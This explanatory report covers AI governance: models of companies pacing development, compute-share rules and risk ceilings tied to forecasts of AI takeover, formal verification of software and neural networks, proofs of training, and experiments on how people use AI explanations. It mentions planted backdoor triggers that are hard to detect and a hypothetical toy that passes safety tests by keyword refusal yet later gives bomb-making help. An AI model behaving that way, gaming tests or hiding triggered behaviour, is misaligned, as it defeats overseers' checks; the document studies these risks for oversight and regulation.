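AI companies often use a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L, during which rivals cannot see a new capability. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can race unnoticed for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g). Its rival then starts racing too, but the firm that raced first keeps its lead until a disaster strikes.

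When the hazard stays between the two cutoffs, pacing can be sustained only if the lag is short enough. With the values above, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 of the model's abstract time units for a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, and about 0.20 for a hazard of 0.7. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Here transparency takes the place of a rule, since the firms restrain themselves without a government forcing them to. They need to know how capable a rival's models are, but not how those models work, and they act on this information because they fear a disaster that would ruin them both.

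### Four ways to slow the leading companies

Governments could also require pacing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), written by a forecasting group, describes four options for the United States:

1. Pause improvements to the most capable models, for instance by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose results and code the company publishes.
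3. Allow companies to use AI in AI research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
4. Cap the risk that each company may create, for example at 1% existential risk a month, as judged by outside assessors.

Auditors could enforce the first three by watching how companies use their chips and models. The fourth requires assessors to judge how dangerous those models are. The AI Futures Project thinks the fourth would be the best option if done well, because it restricts only dangerous progress. It also warns that companies would put pressure on the assessors and that a government could use their judgments to punish companies it disliked. This option would need numerical estimates, which METR's report on the risks from leading companies does not contain. Better understanding of AI could therefore make it possible to replace a crude rule with a more precise one.

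The group offers some figures "for the sake of example". In its example, racing from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. A risk cap reduces that chance to around 40%. The group also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, which limits how long the United States could slow down alone.

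### Safety knowledge as a stock

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses these figures to model whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly danger and a deadline, under which no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late.

An AI company divides its computing power, or compute, among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Its total compute doubles every six months. Capability research moves the company from the first milestone to the second, and it speeds up as the models improve. Quadrupling the compute for capability research only doubles its speed.

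Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which still protects people when later, more capable models arrive. It has diminishing returns. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising that share from 5% to 100% therefore multiplies the speed of learning by 0.5 + 0.5√20, or about 2.74.

The hazard λ is the rate at which catastrophe arrives:

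λ = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] e^(−S)

F is capability and F′ is the speed at which it rises. The first term, h(F), is state hazard, the danger of having a model of that capability in the world. This hazard accumulates over time. The second term is step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Its total depends on how far capability advances, so slowing down reduces it only if safety knowledge grows in the meantime. Safety knowledge, S, multiplies both hazards by e^(−S), so each increase of ln 2 (about 0.69) in S halves them.

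A monthly cap on risk that seems strict can allow a very large total risk, because the hazard adds up over time. If the monthly hazards sum to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At 1% a month for 30 months, H is 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 and the probability is about 26%. If three companies each create that much risk, H is 0.9 and the probability is about 59%.

### The scenario's arithmetic

The ceiling in Gan's scenario is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be 94%.

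Safety research therefore has to cut the hazard by a factor of about 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings. If all compute goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and a delay of 12 months is permitted.

If safety research were less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes (17.2 divided by 30), no policy could keep both promises. The threshold would be higher if the calculation set aside compute for building the final model.

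Gan also describes a policy that keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research and does not improve its models. By then it has four times as much compute, so it can follow the original development path with 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and put the remaining 87.5% into safety research. Gan does not settle whether any policy could succeed if research is between 57% and 69% as productive as assumed.

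At 69%, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. That comparison understates the benefit, because the 75% assumes more productive research, and full speed would be more dangerous with weaker research. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services and get no service for the first 30 months. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as assumed, a version with 7.5 months of initial safety work would reduce that loss to 4.1% and also leave a risk of about 8%.

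The risk is so low because the hazard stays well under the ceiling for most of the 30 months. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling until the deadline, the total risk would be 77%.

### What the numbers rest on

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan infers a figure from the AI Futures Project's example by treating the fall from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause. This implies that a month of research at the usual rate removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Both percentages are the forecasters' illustrative judgments, and attributing the change to a pause is a further assumption.

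Other forecasters give much lower risks. Gan cites one group's estimate of 25% for AI takeover by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. Lowering the 75% does not change the 57% and 69% requirements, because the scenario's ceiling falls in proportion. Doubling the length of full-speed development to 36 months lowers the requirements to 50% and 59%, but raises the share of five-year services lost to the policy to 43%.

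The model's logic is more useful than its percentages. It identifies the quantity that regulators would need to know before they could promise a risk ceiling. But it treats interpretability, other work on aligning AI with its developers' intentions, and testing as a single activity, so it cannot show how much interpretability research contributes.

### A pause without research, and research without a pause

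Gan compares several rules, most of which resemble the AI Futures Project's options. The table shows the risk of catastrophe under each rule if the regulator adjusts it to delay capabilities by up to a year. The risk at full speed is 75% in both columns.

| Rule | Risk if research is as productive as assumed | Risk if research is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 62.7% | 68.6% |
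| Pause, with the freed compute going to safety research | 20.2% | 54.2% |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 16.4% | 59.7% |
| Only older models may assist AI research | 68.2% | 87.1% |
| Monthly risk ceiling, slowing only when the hazard reaches it | 64.5% | 99.5% |

A pause achieves far more when the company uses the time for safety research, but much less if that research is weak. With weak research, some rules, such as a ceiling, can increase the total danger. A ceiling forces the company to develop very slowly, and a moderate hazard that lasts many more months can add up to more danger than a high one that ends soon.

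If safety research produced nothing, slowing development with minimum compute shares would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because the company would have more compute afterwards and pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster. This benefit disappears if rushing is itself dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that compute left unused during an international pause could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended.

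In this scenario, safety research can't reduce the hazard enough without a delay. A company that keeps to the 18-month schedule needs half its compute for capability research. Even if it stopped using compute to serve customers and put the other half into safety research, the scenario's formulas imply that it could reduce the hazard only about 25-fold by the end, less than half of the 57-fold reduction it needs.

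Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates that moving some compute from customers to safety research, without delaying any capability, would cut a 75% risk of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% risk to 14%. If customers could lose only 11.5% of the services due to them during the period, also slowing capability research would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point. Slowing would help more if the limit on lost services were looser.

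Researchers also disagree about when to pause. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the risk is higher and more capable AI can help with safety research. In Gan's scenario, an early pause is usually better because knowledge gained early protects people for longer. Near the end of the scenario, pausing without speeding up safety research does harm, because the existing model is already dangerous and little of the later risk remains to be removed. If the productivity of safety research triples as models improve and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9, but this only lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for starting at once. A late start can also let the risk exceed the monthly ceiling before the pause begins.

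### Competing companies and countries

These calculations assume the company obeys the rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that choose their own speed. Each wants to win the market and bears only part of the danger it creates. They finish the period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint gains. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way.

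Requiring all three to put 25% of their compute into safety research, without limiting their speed, lowers the risk from 75% to 53.6%. The common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1%. Gan finds that openness would work as well as the common rule if every company published its capability research immediately, because nobody could get ahead and they would all slow to the same pace. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

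Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that a government can raise the danger from AI worldwide by slowing its own companies. A risk ceiling or a rule requiring older models can reduce the danger from those companies but let a rival abroad catch up just as AI becomes most dangerous.

Two countries could agree to pause together, but the agreement becomes harder to keep as their stocks of chips grow. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it began two years later. Inspectors then have to detect cheating sooner, which costs more. Cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9, or until month 25.5 if both also do safety research that the other can verify. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. The AI Futures Project's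 plan for an international pause would need the pause to last five years.

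## What mathematical proof can guarantee about an AI system

Enforcing a ceiling on risk requires knowing how dangerous a model is, and enforcing a minimum share of compute for safety research requires knowing how a company used its chips. Formal verification could supply some of this knowledge. It is mainly relevant to step 2 of the substitution argument, the claim that a method can reliably reveal the hidden cause of a harm.

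Proofs can concern the ordinary code around an AI model, a network's outputs over a defined set of inputs, or the record of which computation somebody ran. The first two kinds concern how a system will behave, while the third shows only whether somebody kept to a limit.

### Proofs about ordinary code

Much of an AI product is ordinary software. The bank's credit model sits inside code that fetches an applicant's file, keeps outsiders from reading it and perhaps passes every refusal to a loan officer. A programmer can prove that no refusal bypasses the officer, whatever score the network gives.

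A test shows that a program works on the inputs somebody tried, while a proof covers every input. In early 2026, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a general-purpose AI model rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, and proved the result correct. The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, explains one of the main theorems. For any data d smaller than one gigabyte,

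decompress(compress(d)) = d.

The blogger then had an AI agent attack the new library with more than 105 million automated test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the library's code, but it found a way to crash the program through a part that nobody had verified. It also found a memory error in Lean's underlying software, which every Lean program relies on.

Proofs used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. AI has greatly reduced that work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes a general coding agent that proved all 4,257 theorems it was given from Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time. Whenever the proof checker rejected an attempt, the agent read the error and tried again,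 up to 30 times. It also proved all 318 theorems in an easier collection, where earlier AI systems had proved about one in eight.

People wrote the statements that this agent proved. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that also write the specifications. They produced over 1,200 theorems about three real codebases and found bugs in a drone autopilot. But a proof checker cannot check whether a specification matches what people wanted. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) therefore argues that reviewing and testing specifications matters even more when AI writes the proofs.

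### Bounding what a network can output

A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers set during training, so nobody can reason through it line by line as with ordinary code. Instead, programs called verifiers look for proofs about a network by calculating limits on its output.

Suppose a bank uses a tiny network to deduct points from an applicant's credit score when their reported income differs from the income on their tax return by x thousand dollars. The network has two neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and deducts y = a + b points. The bank wants to prove that the network never deducts more than 1.5 points for a difference of up to $1,000.

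If x lies between −1 and 1, then a lies between 0 and 1, and so does b. Adding the upper limits gives y ≤ 2, which is not good enough. This limit is too loose because a and b can never both be 1. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases:

- If x ≥ 0, then b = 0 and a ≤ 1, so y ≤ 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then a = 0 and b ≤ 1, so y ≤ 1.

Every possible x falls under one of these cases, so two short calculations prove that the network never deducts more than 1 point, even though there are infinitely many inputs. But the number of cases can double with each neuron that needs splitting, and 30 such neurons could produce more than a billion cases. The best verifiers reduce the splitting by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the inputs, which lets them calculate tighter limits.

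Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe problems such as these:

| What the network does | Parameters | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Helps certify that a control system is safe | 1,000–4,000 | The safety conditions hold in every state within set limits |
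| Classifies images, using a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | The answer stays the same if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
| Predicts how long aircraft parts will last | 60,000–262,000 | The prediction moves in the right direction when certain inputs change, among other properties |
| Classifies images, using a large older design | 138 million | The answer stays the same when selected pixels change |

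In the main part of the competition, the winning verifier settled 3,164 problems. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

Many problems remain too hard for verifiers. In the competition report's trial of 60,000 image problems, the same verifier failed to finish 5% within the limit of 1,000 seconds each. Researchers had trained the networks in this trial to resist small changes to images. One network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66.0% would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2/255. A network trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 classified only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. Verifiers also have bugs. The program in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample.

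It may well be possible to prove that the bank's network never lowers a score when income rises. Verifiers already check a similar property in networks for aircraft parts, which have 400 to 800 inputs, about as many as a detailed credit file. However, those checks cover only inputs close to particular examples.

Large language models are far too large for current verifiers. They have billions of parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as the small transformers in the competition. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) points out that even proving that a language model starts every sentence with a capital letter is an NP-complete problem, meaning that no known method solves all such problems efficiently. Proofs about particular networks are still possible, as the competition shows. But even a faster verifier would need a specification, and nobody knows how to express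 "never gives harmful advice" as a condition on a network's numbers.

### The programme for provably safe AI

Some researchers want powerful AI to run only if it has been proven safe. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that AI should discover useful algorithms and then turn them into conventional code with a proof of safety. Chips would run only code with a valid proof. The deployed systems would generally not be neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify, though mechanistic interpretability might help extract the algorithms that networks have learned.

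This plan is attractive because people need not trust whoever wrote the proof. Even a superintelligent AI cannot prove a false theorem, and a simple program can check its proof. But the plan also relies on regulation. Tegmark and Omohundro compare it to drug approval. Society would set the safety standards, and the law would require makers of powerful hardware to enforce them automatically.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader framework with three parts:

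- The specification states mathematically which effects of the AI system are acceptable.
- The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- The verifier produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of traffic and safety rules. The world model would cover the car, the road, the weather and other people's behaviour. Monitors would check during the journey that the model's assumptions still held, and hand control to a simpler backup system if they did not.

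The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check its outputs without anyone understanding how the system produced them. But Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to be understandable, since people have to judge whether it is right.

### The specification and the world model carry the risk

The main objection, which Hatfield-Dodds makes in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is that somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but no proof covered the landing itself. By one analysis that Dickson cites, even perfect software would remove only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

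Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model can be correct without being exact. For example, the model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If it does, any proof that relies on this limit is still valid. The reply adds that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit.

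That is a good answer when engineers can describe a machine's surroundings with cautious limits. It is less convincing for persuasion or new viruses, where a model cautious enough to be correct might have to treat almost every output as dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrower guarantees, such as a proof that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make any pathogen on a given list. That proof would not require simulating a human body, but it would not cover a virus missing from the list.

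Small errors in a world model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe for n steps according to the model will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this lower bound is about 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Verifying an AI system for one short period at a time keeps each guarantee strong, but the risk still accumulates unless people correct the model along the way.

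### How far the programme has come

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a programme in 2024 to put this framework into practice. It hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it had dropped plans to fund a team developing specialised AI for this purpose, because it expected general-purpose models to acquire the necessary skills anyway.

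In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where one idea is a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems.

The programme's near-term work has therefore shifted towards proofs about ordinary code, where AI has made the most difference. Guarantees about what a powerful AI system will do in the world remain a research goal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still describes AI agents that learn checkable world models as a vision, supported by some early results. Even when proofs are easy to produce, people are left with the hardest part, which is getting the specifications and assumptions right. Ammann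 expects trust to depend increasingly on these as proofs become more common.

### Why passing a test may prove little

Stanovsky and colleagues argue that testing, which regulators use for cars and drugs, will not work as a substitute for proving that a large deep learning model is safe. A standard American crash test takes place at 56 km/h. Because force equals mass times acceleration, a car that protects its passengers at that speed should also protect them at lower speeds. No comparable theory lets regulators predict a chatbot's later answers from its answers in a test.

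In one thought experiment, a regulator tests a talking toy on a set of requests in which all the dangerous ones happen to contain the word "help". The toy could pass by refusing every request with that word, then later explain bomb-making to a child who asks without using it.

Stanovsky and colleagues therefore propose regulating AI in two tiers, according to its use. In high-risk uses, such as medical devices and border control, a human would have to oversee and take responsibility for every decision, however well the model did in tests. In low-risk uses, such as games and spam filters, products would carry warning labels like those on cigarettes. Regulators would assign uses to tiers without examining the model's internals.

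Tests can provide evidence about future behaviour, contrary to what the argument implies, although it is right that a test provides little evidence about new kinds of use. If testers draw requests at random from real use, they can estimate the failure rate without any theory of the model. Suppose 3,000 independent requests produce no failures. If the failure rate were 0.1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is lower.

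This estimate no longer holds once people use the model differently or look for failures on purpose, or once developers keep adjusting the model until it passes the same test. Knowing why the model behaves as it does would help in these situations. If interpretability research supplied the missing theory, regulators could rely more on tests and might not need a human behind every high-risk decision. This supports the weak version of the substitution argument, but the theory does not exist yet.

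### Which hidden faults a proof can rule out

Proof can show that a particular fault is absent from a network, which searching for harmful components cannot do. The bank could try to prove that changing an applicant's shopping data alone never moves the score by more than one point. If that is false, the verifier may find an example applicant whose score moves further, which gives the bank a specific case to investigate.

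But somebody has to think of a fault before a proof can check for it. A proof about shopping data would not reveal that the network treats postcodes as a sign of ethnicity. Step 2 concerns causes of harm that nobody has seen, which are the hardest to write into a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a hidden response to a secret trigger can be cryptographically hard to detect, so full access to a model does not by itself prove that it has no planted behaviour.

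Proof can therefore secure step 2 for faults that people can state precisely, in ordinary code and fairly small networks, but not yet for the broad behaviour of large language models.

### Proving which computation somebody ran

Regulators can also ask for evidence of what a company did with its computers. In a proof of training, the developer saves the model's state at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used. An inspector picks some intervals at random, reruns them and compares the results with the saved states. If the developer has falsified 5% of the intervals and the inspector checks 50, the chance of catching at least one false interval is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

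A proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular output. Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs can in principle do this without revealing the model's parameters. Chips can also issue signed reports of the software they are running, though a regulator then has to trust the chip and its maker. Ammann points out that even with an ordinary safety proof, a regulator needs evidence of which system is in use, because the proof might be about a different one.

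These methods could help enforce limits on computing power. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) warns that a developer can stay under such a limit and gain capability by using more computing power when the model runs. In Ansari's example, a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴. Regulators may therefore have to check how companies run their models as well as how they train them.

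Ansari assesses 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling the use of AI models, and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. They work when the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill and resources. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, which is the case a treaty partner would worry about. A record of declared training also does not reveal chips that a country has hidden, so a treaty would need other evidence, such as inspections of data centres.

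None of this requires understanding the model or shows that it is safe. A record that a training run took 10²⁴ operations helps prevent harm only if somebody has set a limit and will act when a company exceeds it. Better records would make bans and limits easier to enforce, and governments might then agree to limits they would reject if they could not check them. Even companies that slowed down voluntarily, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, would need to agree on a pace and compare each other's records with it.

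## Experiments on people who are shown explanations

A specialist can check a proof or a record of computing, but most explanations of AI decisions go to people such as loan officers or doctors, who have a few minutes to decide whether to follow the system's advice. Step 3 of the substitution argument, that a finding reaches someone able to act on it, fails if these people read the explanation and still follow bad advice.

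Researchers test explanations by giving people a task, advice from an AI system and, in some groups, an explanation of the advice. A good explanation should lead people to accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. Overall accuracy can be misleading because, if the AI is usually right, an explanation that makes people accept all its advice will also raise their accuracy.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

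Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report one of the most encouraging recent results in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

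Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The ranked list produced no clear improvement over working alone.

However, the groups did not receive equally good advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. But this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice mattered most.

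Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. Their figures support this mainly in comparison with the ranked list. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the list's first choice 80% of the time and the step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time. But they followed a wrong diagnosis given without an explanation about as often, 30.6% of the time.

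The users and the task closely resemble those in a regulated setting, though no patient's treatment depended on the answers. GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed, was more accurate on its own than any of the groups of radiologists.

### Arguments that persuade people of wrong answers

Radiologists can compare an explanation with the scan, but many people who supervise AI have no such check. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) imitated this situation by showing high-school graduates a language model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The table shows the share of wrong answers that people accepted, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

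| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The full reasoning and the one-sided argument mostly made people accept answers more often. Arguments on both sides helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. But each group had only about 25 people, who together judged about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of six percentage points could easily be due to chance. Even in the best groups, people were wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A summary of the reasoning, which is what leading AI companies usually show users, made little difference.

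Exam problems differ from loan applications, but an official who has a rough knowledge of the subject and cannot check the answer is in much the same position as these participants.

People also judge reasoning by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in a model's step-by-step reasoning and found that participants' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer. Those who agreed tended to miss the errors. An overseer who shares a system's prejudice is therefore less likely to notice it.

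An explanation can also distract people from better evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), non-experts judged factual claims with an AI system's help and could open the evidence behind its verdict. They relied on this evidence throughout, but opened it less often when they also had a written explanation, unless the explanation seemed weak. A loan officer might similarly read an AI's account of an applicant instead of the applicant's file.

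### Earlier experiments with simpler models

Researchers found similar problems before language models were common. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and everyone saw the same predictions. Some people also saw the formula, which added up an amount for each feature, while others saw a black box.

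People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no more likely to follow its predictions on ordinary apartments, where following them would have improved their estimates. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not. This effect was small. The test statistics imply that seeing the formula accounted for about 1% of the variation between participants. The effect appeared again in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

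The likely cause was too much information. In the fourth experiment, the difference almost disappeared when the screen pointed out that the apartment was unusual. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments.

The participants were lay people with nothing at stake, but the formula closely resembles a credit scorecard, the kind of readable model that Rudin recommends for lending. A readable model may still help an expert who examines it before anyone uses it, a case this experiment did not test.

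Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had mostly used AI systems much more accurate than their users. In those studies, explanations brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI alone would have been even more accurate. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 online workers to judge beer or book reviews or answer logic questions from a law school admission test.

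On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence were right 89% of the time. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI as well gave 88%, so the explanation added nothing. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. In a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked, only 5% of those shown explanations reported using them to check the AI's reasoning, while 9% reported using them to read faster. The explanations were of a common type, and a regulator could easily require a confidence score instead, although judging beer reviews is not itself a regulated task.

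### Clinicians with a biased model

The closest match to the hidden fault in the bank's network is a trial in hospital medicine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read short case reports and had to work out why the patients could not breathe properly. Everyone saw some cases without AI, some with advice from an ordinary model, and three with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on.

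| Advice | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' 73% accuracy without AI. The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points lost, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial is therefore consistent with heatmaps helping clinicians recover more than half of the lost accuracy, but also with heatmaps reducing accuracy further.

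According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps marked irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of older patients. Clinicians could see this sign of the fault and were free to reject the model's advice, but seeing it made little difference. To use such a heatmap, a clinician has to work out why the model used bone density and what that implies about its diagnosis. The result is strong evidence against step 3 for this kind of explanation. US guidance on medical software relies on that step when it asks developers to let clinicians review a model's reasoning.

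Studies with realistic advice show a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI advice raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and explanations again added no significant gain.

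### Hundreds of experiments together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. It reports differences in standard deviations, which puts results from different tasks on the same scale. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Providing an explanation made no significant difference.

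People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the collection used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well also know when to overrule the AI.

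In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) later had AI agents search for, read and combine studies of generative AI. The agents had covered 420 papers by October 2026. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This time, however, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone.

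This is the best statistical evidence that explanations have become more useful, perhaps because language models write them in ordinary prose. But the experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. Even if people did better with AI than alone, they did not necessarily catch more errors, because the experiments include writing and other creative tasks in which nobody is supervising a decision.

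### A model that must decide through readable features

A regulator could require a model to explain its decisions and also to base them on features that people understand and the law permits. In *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, Kenny and Shah (2024) tried this with data from a global insurance company. Their language model reads a statement about a car accident and decides whether the insured driver is liable, not liable or partly liable. It must base this decision on eight concepts, such as whether the other driver took defensive action. An expert decided in advance whether each concept should count for or against each verdict. Training could change how strongly a concept counted, but not its direction.

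On the insurance statements, where guessing would give 33%, this model was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the original black box. On a public set of beer reviews, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 77.4%. The average loss was 7.3 percentage points. Most of the loss on the insurance statements came from having the model read each sentence separately, which helped it recognise the approved concepts. When Kenny and Shah let a model of the same design learn its own concepts, its accuracy was 63.3%, so the approved concepts accounted for about 2.5 of the 7.9 points lost. A version that read the whole statement at once and used the approved concepts reached 66.3%, but it picked the correct concept less than half as often.

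Even the model that read sentences separately scored the correct concept highest for only 46% of the insurance passages that people had labelled. This was partly because the concepts were vague, since two teams of human labellers agreed only 61% of the time. An inspector who relied on the model's top concept would often get the wrong reason for a verdict.

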